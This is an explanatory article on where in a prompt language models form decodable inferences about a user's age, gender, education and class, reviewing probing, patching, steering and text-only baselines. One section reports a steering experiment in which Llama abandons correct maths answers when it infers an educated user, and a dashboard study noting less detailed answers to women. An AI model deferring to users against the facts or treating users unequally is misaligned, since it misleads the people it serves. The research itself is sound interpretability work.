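# At which token positions language models form inferences about who the user is

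## Tokens, activations and what it means to locate an inference about the user

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and a chatbot uses one to continue a conversation. People rarely describe themselves to a chatbot, but their messages reveal a good deal about them through details such as a name, a topic, a spelling habit or a mention of a grandchild. The model's internal state comes to carry some of this information. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal state of an open chat model and predicted from it the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used the term "user model" for the information about the user that a language model carries, not for the language model itself.

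An attribute is a property of the user, such as age or native language, and a cue is anything in the text that bears on one. Because a message reaches the model piece by piece, an attribute may first become readable in the model's state at the cue, a few words later, at the end of the message, or only once the model is asked about it. Few studies have gone through a prompt token by token. Most read the model's state at one or a few positions, often after the message has ended, so their claims about when an inference forms depend on how well those positions were chosen.

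### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A token's position is its place in the sequence, counted from the start of the prompt. A single revealing word can take up several positions. For example, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

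Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (5,120 of them in the model that Chen and colleagues studied), and a stack of layers then updates that vector. Its value at a given layer and position is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running vector at each position the name "residual stream": every layer reads from it and adds its own result back, and what one layer has added stays unless a later layer actively deletes it. Write x(i, l) for the activation at position i after layer l. Leaving out some rescaling, the update that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out has two steps:

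m(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + Attention[x(1, l−1), …, x(i, l−1)]

x(i, l) = m(i, l) + Feedforward[m(i, l)]

The feedforward step works on each position alone. Attention takes a weighted sum over positions, with weights that depend on the contents of the vectors, and in a standard transformer it is the only operation that moves information from one position to another, as *Sightline* (2026) notes. (Some hybrid models also use so-called state-space layers, which move information too, but these also run from left to right.)

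The list inside the attention bracket stops at i because of the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Before the first layer, the vector at position i depends only on token i. Each layer then computes a new vector at i from the vectors at positions up to i, so if those depend only on tokens up to i, the new vector does too. The activation at a position is therefore a function of that token and the ones before it at every layer, and later text doesn't change it.

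Suppose a user writes: "My wife and I need a mortgage. We were the first two women to marry in our town." The activations at "wife" may favour a male user, and the causal mask prevents the later word "women" from changing them. The estimate can change only from "women" onwards, where the model can attend to both words, though later positions can also still attend to the earlier activations. The same prompt can therefore contain two incompatible estimates, and which one a study finds depends on the position it examines. The mask applies to the whole conversation, including the model's own replies, because each new token is added to the end of the same sequence.

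Later text does not change the activations at earlier positions, but later layers can overwrite what earlier layers computed at the same position. In some models, certain attention layers cover only a sliding window of recent tokens, so those layers cannot attend directly to activations from before the window.

Even small changes to the text before a word can affect how well probes read information from the word's activations. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured how well probes could read a word's letters from its activations in 16 models. Opening the sentence with "In the word" rather than "The word" changed the result as much as placing a question before the word did. Anyone comparing activations at a cue across two messages therefore has to keep the text before the cue the same.

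### Probes, patching and steering

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. The researcher collects texts whose users have known attributes, runs the model on them, saves the activation x at a chosen layer and position, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out near 1 for users with the attribute and near 0 for the rest. Accuracy on texts held back from the fitting is the result. If it is well above chance, the attribute is decodable at that layer and position. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its shortcomings. One is that a probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which label; researchers test for this with control tasks that give words random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*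 (2026) recounts. Another is selection. *Why2Speak* (2026) chose its layers inside the training data, because picking the best layer on the test set makes the score too optimistic. Picking the best token position on the test set has the same effect.

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that uses two prompts differing in one respect, such as "my husband" and "my wife". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the reply moves towards that of the first prompt, the activation carried information about the difference. Repeating this over layers and positions shows where that information affects the reply. Patches before the changed word have no effect, because the causal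 mask makes the two runs identical up to that point. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of patching matters. Copying from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that lacks it tests whether an activation is sufficient, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results because, if two positions hold the same information, overwriting either one alone may not change the reply. A patch also picks up everything that differs between the prompts. Swapping "husband" for "wife" changes both the spouse's gender and the user's likely gender, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on the reply.

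In steering, researchers shift a model's activations along a chosen direction and observe the output. Chen and colleagues replaced the activation x with x + N·v, where v is a direction taken from a probe and N is the strength. They used N = 8 in layers 20 to 29 and steered at the last input token, repeatedly, until the reply was complete. Successful steering shows that the reply responds to that direction. It is poor evidence about when the model forms an inference about the user, because the experimenter decides where to steer, and strong steering may produce states that the model never reaches unaided.

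### Decodable, inferred, used

The claim "the model knows the user is a woman by this token" can mean that her gender is decodable at that token, that the model has inferred more than the words reveal, or that the information affects the reply.

Decodability is the weakest of these claims. If the user has written "as a mother of three", a probe will find her gender, but so will a program that counts words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input text can reach. Published probes on Llama 2 predict the coordinates of places around the world from their names with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 (1 would be perfect). Garg found that the spelling of the names alone reaches 0.61, so the probes do clearly better than the floor. For places in New York City, the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36 against a floor of 0.33, which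 is little or no evidence that the activations contain location information beyond what the spelling provides.

Activations are computed from the words, so strictly they cannot contain more information about the user than the words do, but a model can add computation and knowledge from its training. The sensible comparison is therefore between a probe and a simple text classifier fitted on the same labelled examples. If the probe does better, the model has made some information easier to extract than it was from the text. This test is demanding for user attributes because Garg's text classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98 on one widely used set of conversations.

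*Why2Speak* shows how comparing probes with a text classifier helps establish when a model makes a decision. It studies a model that decides whether to intervene. Probes could predict the decision before the model had done any reasoning, but they beat a text classifier only modestly at that point, compared with a wide margin after the reasoning. Without the text classifier, the early probe score would have looked like evidence that the model had already decided.

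A probe can read information from a model's activations even when the reply does not depend on it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance, on trials where the model had answered wrongly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this pattern and its converse in vision models that count objects. At some final-layer positions, a probe reads the count easily although patching them changes nothing, while at some middle-layer positions patching flips the answer although probes recover little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) concludes from a study of a truth probe that only intervention can identify the features that drive behaviour, and that the probe's weights alone cannot.

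### A working definition

As a working definition, take the earliest position of an inference to be the first token position at which a probe beats a text-only baseline, fitted on the same prefix, by a margin set in advance. In symbols, it is the smallest t for which

A_probe(t) − A_text(t) ≥ δ,

where A stands for accuracy on held-out messages and the prefix is everything up to and including token t. This is a stipulation, though it has a close precedent in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which counts a probe as evidence only if it beats both the most common label and a classifier on the prompt's text, and reports the margin. The words "same prefix" are there because of the causal mask. A baseline that sees the whole message has read words that the activation at token t could not reflect, and would make the inference look later than it is.

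As a hypothetical example, a dataset contains two thousand messages like "I learned to type on a Remington. Which laptop should I buy?", and the attribute is whether the user is over 60. Half the messages are from people over 60, and they are all identical except for the cue: a Remington, a Hermes, a Chromebook, a ThinkPad and so on. The text classifier learns the common names from its training examples but not the rare ones. The language model can recognize rare names too, because it was trained on text about typewriters.

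| Last token read | Probe | Text-only baseline, same prefix | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Remington (the cue) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| . | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Which | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| ? | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

With δ = 0.10, the earliest position is the full stop after "Remington". Before the cue, all the messages have identical activations, so no probe could beat chance. At the cue, the probe's score jumps to 0.70. A study without a baseline would place the inference there, but a word counter gets most of that gain. The score dips at "Which" because the information is harder to read at the new position, although the activation at the full stop is unchanged and attention can still reach it. The second sentence contains no evidence about age, so the rise at the question mark comes from further processing. A study that probed only the question mark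 would find the largest margin but could not determine where the inference first formed.

The definition has limitations. A stronger text classifier raises the baseline and can push the earliest position later. A failed probe shows only that this kind of classifier found nothing at this layer, so the result is better read as "by this token at the latest". If enough positions are tested, one will clear the margin by luck, which is a reason to require that the lead persist over the next few tokens. Real messages do not line up as the invented ones do, so their positions have to be counted from the cue. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) did this in a toy model, scoring its probes by their distance from a changed bracket. The definition also does not cover whether the reply ever depends on the inference.

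### Where studies read

Five reading positions recur, and they license different conclusions about timing.

- The cue token. A reading here can show that the model draws the inference as soon as the cue arrives, but it is also where a probe most easily passes off the identity of the word as an inference. It may be too early as well. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes at the end of a sentence carried over to other kinds of grammatical error more widely than probes at the critical word did.
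- The last token of the user's message. The whole message is now available, so success shows that the inference has formed by the end, and leaves open where. Failure is ambiguous, because a signal can fade. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026), a reading of how concrete a noun is correlated with human ratings at about 0.98 when the noun came last, and at about 0.80 when more words followed it. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) searched the last five positions of its prompts and found that the intensity of a described pain or pleasure was easiest to decode two to four tokens before the end.
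- The template tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the assistant's reply. They are the same in every conversation, so whatever a probe reads there about the user has come from elsewhere through attention. They are a natural place to look for what the model has to hand as it begins to answer. They come too late to date anything within the message.
- The end of an elicitation suffix. Chen and colleagues appended "I think the [attribute] of this user is" and read the last token, and *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) adopted the same sentence, using it at four points in a conversation. Thanks to the mask, the suffix leaves the message's own activations untouched. But it adds positions at which the model can do new work, on a question that the user never asked. Success shows that the model can produce the attribute on request from what it has read so far. Whether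 it would have done so unprompted remains open.
- The average over all tokens, or over a span, as in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026). Averaging steadies a noisy signal and discards its position, so one strong token and fifty weak ones can look alike. It can show that the information is somewhere in the span.

Moving a probe from one of these positions to another is risky, because the same information may take a different form there. The evidence is mixed. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained probes at different token positions, on a property unrelated to users, and found that their directions partly agreed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 that separated factual from non-factual answers, always reading at the answer token, and then replayed long conversations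 before the questions. For questions about the conversation's own topic, the direction flipped, so that factual answers landed on the non-factual side, while generic science questions stayed roughly where they had been. Steering along a single direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. A direction for "the user is a woman" may be no steadier. Fitting a separate probe at each position avoids the problem but requires many classifiers, each with its own noise. Using a single probe throughout the message takes less training, but if its accuracy falls, the information may have disappeared or only changed form.

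## Llama 2 and four demographic traits: reading the user at the end of a message

Chen and colleagues probed the same conversations at two of these positions, the last token of the user's message and the end of an elicitation suffix. Later studies have reused their probes, suffix and data, so the weaknesses of the original study matter for them too.

In 2023, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event (Weaver, 2025, *Inside the Black Box*). Portuguese speakers often have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used the masculine and recommended a suit. When Viégas suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to the feminine. The exchange led Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, a colleague at Harvard, to wonder whether the system held an estimate of the user's gender, and what other traits it might be estimating. *The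 System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposed that chatbots should show such estimates on a dashboard.

The switch to the feminine may occur simply because feminine adjectives are common in text about dresses, so it does not prove that the model has an estimate of the user's gender. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) grant in *Dashboards for AI* that the switch "doubtless reflects the statistics of the training data". To learn more, their group needed a model whose activations they could inspect, so they used Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta with 13 billion parameters.

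### Role-played users and two kinds of probe

Fitting a probe takes thousands of conversations whose users have known attributes. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself write them, each playing a user with an assigned attribute. Garg counted 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute in the released data. Age has four classes (child, adolescent, adult, older adult), gender has two, and education and socioeconomic status have three each.

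The label on each conversation is therefore the instruction that the writing model received, and it is only as accurate as that model's imitation of how such a person talks. Chen's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, explains that the researchers removed a non-binary class from the dataset because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation and the resulting classifiers also had problems. A milder stereotype, such as a child who only asks about dinosaurs, would be harder to notice. At a 2025 workshop that Weaver describes, participants complained that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and they asked for studies of real conversations.

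For each attribute, Chen and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes. The reading probes, trained at the end of the elicitation suffix, reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The control probes read the last token of the user's message with nothing appended, and reached 0.91 to 0.96. The reading probe did better on every attribute, by two or three percentage points.

The gap is only two or three points, but the suffix may still cause the model to make the inference. Suppose a user writes, "My granddaughter showed me how to use this. Can you help me with a toast for her wedding?" By the end of the message, the activations may represent only the granddaughter, the wedding and the request, because the model can write a decent toast without estimating the user's age. After the suffix "I think the age of this user is", the next word has to be an age, and the layers at the added positions can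 combine the clues to predict it. A probe at the end of the suffix would then detect an inference that did not exist when the message ended.

The gap between the probes does not measure how often this happens. The role-played users reveal their traits so openly that both probes score close to the maximum, so the suffix can add little. With a single oblique cue like the granddaughter, the gap might be much larger. The control probes are better evidence about timing because they show that an attribute is readable by the end of the message even when nobody has asked about it. They do not show at which word, or even in which turn of a long conversation, it became readable.

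### Why the less accurate probes steer better

When Chen and colleagues steered Llama with both sets of probes, the control probes worked better, although they were less accurate. *Demo of our TalkTuner system* notes that earlier work on models' representations of themselves had found the same mismatch.

The reading position probably explains part of this difference. At the end of the suffix, the model is about to name an age or a gender, so the direction that best separates the classes there may largely encode which word comes next. Steering along that direction while the model is recommending a holiday would then make it more likely to say "child" where the word doesn't fit. The control probe learned its direction at the point where the model is about to answer an ordinary request, which is close to the state that steering has to change.

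There is also a general reason why the best classifier need not be the best steering direction. Suppose that the activations of two groups of users have means μ₀ and μ₁ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the components of the activation vary together within a group. If both groups are normally distributed, the most accurate linear classifier has weights proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

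while the average difference between the groups is just μ₁ − μ₀. The two directions can differ a good deal. Imagine one component that rises with the user's wealth and also with the formality of the message, and another that rises with formality alone. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, because that cancels the formality and leaves a cleaner reading of wealth. Steering along the same weights would make the model treat the user as richer and the message as less formal, a combination that the training conversations may hardly contain. So a probe can gain accuracy by using components that have nothing to do with the attribute, and those components get in the way when its weights serve for steering.

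As the researchers used the control probes to steer Llama more strongly towards "upper class", it recommended more expensive New York apartments and cars, with no change to the chat history. The slides of a 2024 talk by Viégas and Wattenberg, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, give another example, in which a user in Boston asks how to get to Hawaii. Llama offered direct and connecting flights when socioeconomic status was set to middle, but replied that there were no direct flights when it was set to low.

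### Nineteen people and a dashboard

This work produced TalkTuner, a dashboard that displayed the probes' confidence in each class beside the chat and updated it after every turn. Users could also set an attribute themselves, which steered the model accordingly, and then regenerate the reply. In Weaver's example, mentioning a transistor radio might move the age estimate to "older adult".

Nineteen people tried it. The estimates grew more accurate as the conversations went on, and after six turns they were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. Accuracy was much higher on role-played conversations, at 94% or more, but the probes were trained without any text from real users. The 78% figure shows that they learned more than the quirks of two language models.

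The 78% average is weak evidence of accuracy, because a fixed guess might do as well. Weaver calls the participants students. If all nineteen were adults with a college education and about half were women, a program that always answered "adult, college, female" would be right about age and education every time and about gender half the time, or 83% overall. The improvement from turn to turn is better evidence, because a fixed answer cannot improve. It suggests that the readable estimate builds up over several messages, though one reading per turn is not enough to tell which words changed it.

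Participants also used the dashboard to look for unequal treatment, and they noticed that the chatbot gave women less detailed answers than men. This observation, made in passing and without a controlled comparison, lowered some participants' trust in the system. Eight participants were surprised that the user model existed and by how accurate it was. Some worried that a person with little money might dislike having to set a slider to "low".

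### How much the words alone give away

Garg later measured how well a program could predict the labels of the released conversations without a language model. The program counted single words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of two to four characters, weighted rarer ones more heavily, and fed the result to a linear classifier. Garg trained the classifier on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest.

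| Attribute | Chance | Word and character counts (95% interval) | Control probe | Reading probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Every reading probe scores within the interval around the text classifier's score, and every control probe scores below the classifier's score itself. A gender probe at 0.94 is well above chance but only two points ahead of the text classifier, which counts letters, and that lead could easily be luck.

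Garg puts such comparisons on a common scale. Besides the floor, which here is the text classifier's score, it has a ceiling, which is what the full input could support. The distance between them is the headroom, the range in which a probe can show that the model adds something. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. For the gender reading probe, the rounded scores give

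U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25,

and Garg's unrounded scores give 0.27. So the probe recovers about a quarter of what the word counts miss. But the floor is itself an estimate. If it were 0.89, the bottom of its interval, U would be 0.45, and if it were 0.94, the top, U would be zero. For the education control probe, the same formula gives −1.17, which sounds dramatic and stems from a deficit of four points divided by a headroom of three. Garg accordingly relies on the plain comparison of scores for these data and not on U.

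With so little headroom, the working definition of an inference's earliest position also cannot be met. It requires a probe to beat the text classifier by ten points, but with floors between 0.92 and 0.98, even a perfect probe would lead by only two to eight. These conversations can show where an inference first forms only if the two are compared at early prefixes, where the words do not yet reveal the trait.

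The text classifier still scored 0.91 to 0.98 when given only the user's turns, so the revealing words come from the user. These scores are also the fairest baseline for the control probes, because activations at the end of a user's message cannot reflect the reply that follows.

Garg then trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The released data have no Llama-written conversations for education. Garg infers that the classifier had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations rather than the attribute.

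That inference holds better for age and socioeconomic status than for gender. A classifier trained and tested on Llama's own conversations scored 0.93 for age and 0.97 for socioeconomic status, so moving from one writer to the other lowers the scores by five points for age and seven for socioeconomic status. For gender, it scored only 0.77, close to the 0.76 scored by the classifier trained on GPT-3.5's text. Most of the apparent fall on gender therefore seems to occur because Llama's imaginary men and women are harder to tell apart by their wording, whichever conversations the classifier learns from.

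Either way, the change of writer gives a probe more room to outperform the text classifier than the pooled data do. If a probe trained on GPT-3.5's conversations kept an accuracy of 0.94 for gender on Llama's, it would lead the text classifier by 18 points. The published scores come from the pooled data, so they don't test this. Garg's analysis of a different set of probes includes a similar test. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, reached 0.97, while the text classifier fell to chance. Wording learned from the number comparisons was useless for the translations, so the probes must have used something the language model had computed.

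Garg's conclusion about user attributes is only that the accuracies do not establish that Llama has a user model. They are not evidence against one either, because the role-played users were supposed to reveal the attribute. On these conversations, a model that infers gender very well would yield no higher accuracy than one that just passes the words along. Data in which the wording does not reveal the attribute would distinguish the two kinds of model.

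### Whether steering answers the objection

Steering seems to avoid this problem. A text classifier may predict the label perfectly without its weights corresponding to anything inside Llama, but adding a control probe's direction to the activations changes what Llama recommends, so the probe has found something the model uses. Garg's method does not test causal use, so it provides no evidence against this.

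It is less clear what the model uses. The direction called "upper-class user" might represent a fact about the person or expensive things as a topic. Pushing the model towards luxury in general would also make it suggest more expensive apartments and cars. The wording of the training conversations matches the label so closely that a probe fitted to them could pick up either direction. The Hawaii example is a little harder to explain by topic, since Llama denied that direct flights exist, but it is a single reply.

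A better test would steer an attribute and measure something unrelated to the attribute's usual vocabulary. A 2026 forum post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, comes close. It steers the same Llama model with TalkTuner's education direction. In each of 1,000 trials, the model had correctly answered a grade-school maths problem, and the user then confidently asserted a wrong answer without arguing for it. The experiment measured how often the model gave in, and also covered the reverse case, in which the model had been wrong and the user gave the right answer.

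| Steering | Gave in to a wrong correction | Accepted a right correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |
| Random direction, same strength | no change | 85% |

The arithmetic is no more typical of educated people than of others, so a push towards educated vocabulary does not obviously explain why the model gives in to the user. Deference to a user the model infers is educated explains this well. It also explains why the model accepted valid corrections less readily when the researcher steered it towards "uneducated".

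Still, the two columns move together, as they would if the direction simply made the model more agreeable. The random direction is a weak control for this. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular one (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.014), so the control shows little more than that a push of this size does not by itself change the model's answers. Steering with a direction for formality or agreement would be a stronger test.

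The steering results answer part of the objection, because they make it hard to argue that the probes found only an unused trace of the words. They leave open whether the direction represents the user and, like any steering result, they do not show when the model forms the inference.

### The Rolls-Royce test

Viégas and Wattenberg had raised much the same worry about their own probes in the slides of their 2024 talk, asking whether the probe has found "a world model or a word model". From the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe classed the user as wealthy. It might have done so because the user owns an expensive car, or because the word "Rolls-Royce" is associated with wealth.

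To tell these apart, the group wrote two sets of messages that named the same car brands but gave the car a different owner. The first set used the form "I have a Kia car", with brands running from cheap to expensive: Kia, Hyundai, Toyota, Honda and so on up to Ferrari, Lamborghini, Bugatti and Rolls-Royce. The second used "George told me his friend has a Kia car". If the probe responded only to the brand, its estimate of the user's wealth should rise with the price of the brand in both sets.

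The estimate rose with the price of the user's own car but stayed flat for the car of George's friend, according to Viégas's description of the graph in *Lecture Notes*, the transcript of an earlier talk at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute. The group then tried "My dad has a Kia car", and the estimate rose with the price, but less than it did for the user's own car. A sensible person would conclude roughly the same about someone whose father drives a Rolls-Royce.

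This answers Garg more directly than steering does, although it came first. Garg's text classifier adds up a score for each word, word pair and run of characters. In "I have a Kia car" and "George told me his friend has a Kia car", every pair or run that includes the brand is the same, such as "a Kia" and "Kia car". Replacing Kia with Rolls-Royce therefore adds the same terms to the total in both sentences. The effect could be somewhat smaller in the longer sentence, because classifiers of this kind usually scale their counts by text length, but it could not vanish. A sum of word scores cannot produce a rising line for one sentence and a flat line for the other, because it does not combine the brand with its owner.

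The result covers only one attribute and one kind of possession, and the talks present it as curves without accuracies or error bars. Ownership is also not the only difference between "George told me his friend has" and "I have". The first is longer and puts the car inside a reported clause, where any cue might leave a weaker trace at the position the probe reads. The father's car is some evidence against this explanation, because it belongs to someone else and still shifts the estimate, but "My dad has" is also grammatically simple. Comparing "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car" with "My boss has a Rolls-Royce car" would hold the grammar fixed and change only what the car implies about the user.

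The slides do not specify the token at which the probe read these messages, so it is unclear when Llama made the inference. If the probe read the last token of the message, the flat line would mean that Llama had already inferred whose car it was, and what that implied about the user, before it was asked about the user. If the probe read the end of a suffix about "this user", Llama might have connected car and owner only after the suffix directed it to the user. Running both kinds of probe on the same list of brands would show whether Llama made the connection before the suffix. To find the word at which the estimate moves, researchers would have to change one cue at a time and follow the effect through the message.

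## From a changed word to the last token: tracing which cues move the estimate

*What gives you away*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes such an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The experiment used 520 minimal pairs, made by changing one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages on everyday topics such as travel, cooking and tech support. Some edits added an emoji, slang, a price word such as "cheapest", a statement about the user or an expression of feeling. Others made the grammar more complex, removed capitals or punctuation, introduced typos, swapped in synonyms or British spellings, or turned "I'm" into "I am". None of the edits involved names, which *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports also shift probes for gender and race.

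Five probes then estimate age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood from the final token of each version. They replicate the probes that Chen and colleagues trained on Llama 2. The post does not specify whether an elicitation suffix came before the final token, but there may have been one, because the post's author quotes 94% accuracy for gender, the figure Chen and colleagues reported with the suffix. If so, the pairs show which cues change the answer to a question about the user, but not necessarily what the model had inferred when the message ended.

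### Measuring a shift

The score w · x + b, which a probe converts into a probability p, is called the logit. It equals ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If x is the final-token activation for the original message and x′ the one for the edited message, the shift is

(w · x′ + b) − (w · x + b) = w · (x′ − x).

The constant b cancels. A probe that leans towards "male" on every message can therefore still measure how far an edit moves the estimate.

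Almost any edit will move the activations a little, so the author compared each kind with random edits. Adding an emoji moved the gender logit by 0.62 on average, and random edits moved it by 0.035. The post reports a z-score of 23.4, meaning the two effects are 23.4 standard deviations apart. If the author calculated it in the usual way, the standard deviation is (0.62 − 0.035) / 23.4, or 0.025 logits.

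The score is so high largely because random edits change the estimate so little. A shift of 0.62 roughly doubles the odds that the user is a woman. For a message that starts at 0.94 male, it lowers the estimate to 0.89. Random edits may also be too weak a comparison, since an emoji is unusual in a message. Inserting another rare symbol with no social associations would test for that.

| Attribute | Edits with the largest shifts (z-score where given) | How often the predicted class changed |
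| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Emoji (23.4), statement about the user (14.2), expression of feeling (11.8), slang (8.9), spelling and punctuation (7.0) | Emoji: 15% of relevant messages, always from male to female |
| Education | More complex grammar (7.2), statement about the user (6.8) | Lowercase or no punctuation: 7%, downwards. Typos: 8%, downwards with one exception |
| Socioeconomic status | Statement about the user, price words, slang | Price words: 27%. Emoji: 25% |
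| Mood | Expression of feeling, then emoji and slang | Emoji: 50% |

Using British spelling or writing out contractions barely changed the estimates of any of the five attributes. The mood probe is a doubtful measure of the user's mood because, in the author's separate work, it only partly distinguished the user's own emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation.

Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the predicted class in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget words such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. The author suggests that the difference may come from the training text or from the people who rated the model's answers during training. It could also arise because neutral messages already sit close to the boundary between middle and upper class, so a small push upwards would change the class while an equal push downwards would not. The average shifts in logits would show whether "five-star"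 is a stronger cue than "cheapest".

The author retrained the probes on three larger models and ran all 520 pairs again. Across the 50 combinations of edit and attribute, the rank correlation with the original results was 0.91 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.92 for OLMo-2-7B. The z-scores agreed less well in size. For emoji and gender, the z-score was 22.4 on Gemma but below 10 on the other two models. For grammar and education, it ranged from 5.8 to 15.0.

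This agreement may be weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because the four sets of probes presumably learned from the same role-played conversations. If the women in those conversations used more emoji, a probe on any model would learn to treat emoji as a sign that the user is female. An easy check would be to run the 520 pairs through Garg's text classifier, which predicted the conversations' labels about as well as Chen's probes did. If the classifier ranked the cues in much the same order, the ranking would mostly reflect the training data.

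### The male default

The gender probe gives a 0.94 probability that the user is male for a neutral question and about 0.50 for "As a mum of three". Several readers of the post took the second figure as a sign that something was wrong. The author replied by converting the probabilities to logits.

| Phrase | Probability of male | Logit | Shift from neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 2.75 | – |
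| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 5.5 | +2.75 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0.50 | 0 | −2.75 |

The two phrases move the estimate equally far in opposite directions, but their effects on the probability differ greatly. "Dad" raises it by only 0.056, while "mum" lowers it by 0.44. Neither phrase clearly changes the predicted class.

The default therefore makes a changed label a poor guide to when evidence arrives. Suppose the logit starts at 2.75 and a message contains a series of cues, each of which lowers it as much as the average emoji does. If the shifts add up, the label stays male through four cues and changes at the fifth, when the logit falls to −0.35. Dating the inference by the label would place it at the fifth cue, although every cue moved the estimate by the same amount. For a male user, the label would be right before the model had read any evidence.

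Accuracy has the same weakness, since it counts labels. A probe applied at a token position where its constant b doesn't fit may label everyone male and reach only 50% accuracy on a balanced set, even though it already gives women's messages lower "male" scores than men's. Measures that ignore the constant, such as the AUC, avoid this problem. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen man's message gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's.

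A commenter on the post asked whether the default came from the model or only from the probe. The author replied that the training set had equal numbers of men and women. The author also reported that when asked the user's gender after one neutral message, the model output "male" 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the probe.

Neither point is decisive. Balanced training places the boundary between role-played men and women, and a neutral message doesn't closely resemble either group. If the role-played men wrote in a plain style and the women in a more distinctive one, the probe would classify plain messages as male whatever the model had inferred. The 78% is better evidence, but answers to direct questions have their own biases. In *do llms change their minds about their users and know it*, a Llama 3.2 model of the same size overwhelmingly answered "child" when asked for the user's age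 group, whatever the user's age, although probes could identify the right group from its activations.

Strangely, the probe scores "My husband and I" as 0.97 male and "My wife and I" as 0.95. In a follow-up, the author found that the husband phrase consistently scored as more male, by around 0.56 logits, while "I have a husband" scored as female. Mentioning a brother, a sister or a person with a gendered name also moved the estimate towards that person's gender. So the probe partly picks up the gender of whoever appears in the text. This error is nearly as large as the average emoji effect, so it is unclear how much of the emoji effect reflects an inference about the user and how much reflects a feminine tone in the text.

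### From the edited token to the final one

An emoji at the end of a message is close to the token that the probe reads, which might explain its strong effect. But moving the emoji into the middle of the message preserved 89% of the shift across the gender and socioeconomic conditions tested, so most of the effect does not depend on the emoji coming last. The result does not show how the information reaches the final token. The final token could attend directly to the emoji, or to later tokens that already carry the information.

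To trace the information through the layers, the author used activation patching on the ten pairs with the largest shifts in each category. This copied activations from one version of a message into the other, one layer at a time, at the token positions the two versions share. The author then measured how much of the difference in the probe's reading remained. In early layers, the signal was concentrated around the edited tokens, which the patch did not change. It then spread to the shared tokens and finally reached the last one. The median depth of this move was around layer 16 of 28 for emoji and statements about the user, and around layer 6 for contractions.

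Expanding a contraction barely changes any probe's output, so the layer 6 result describes the path of a very small difference. It doesn't establish that the model handles wording early and infers the user's gender from an emoji only in its middle layers.

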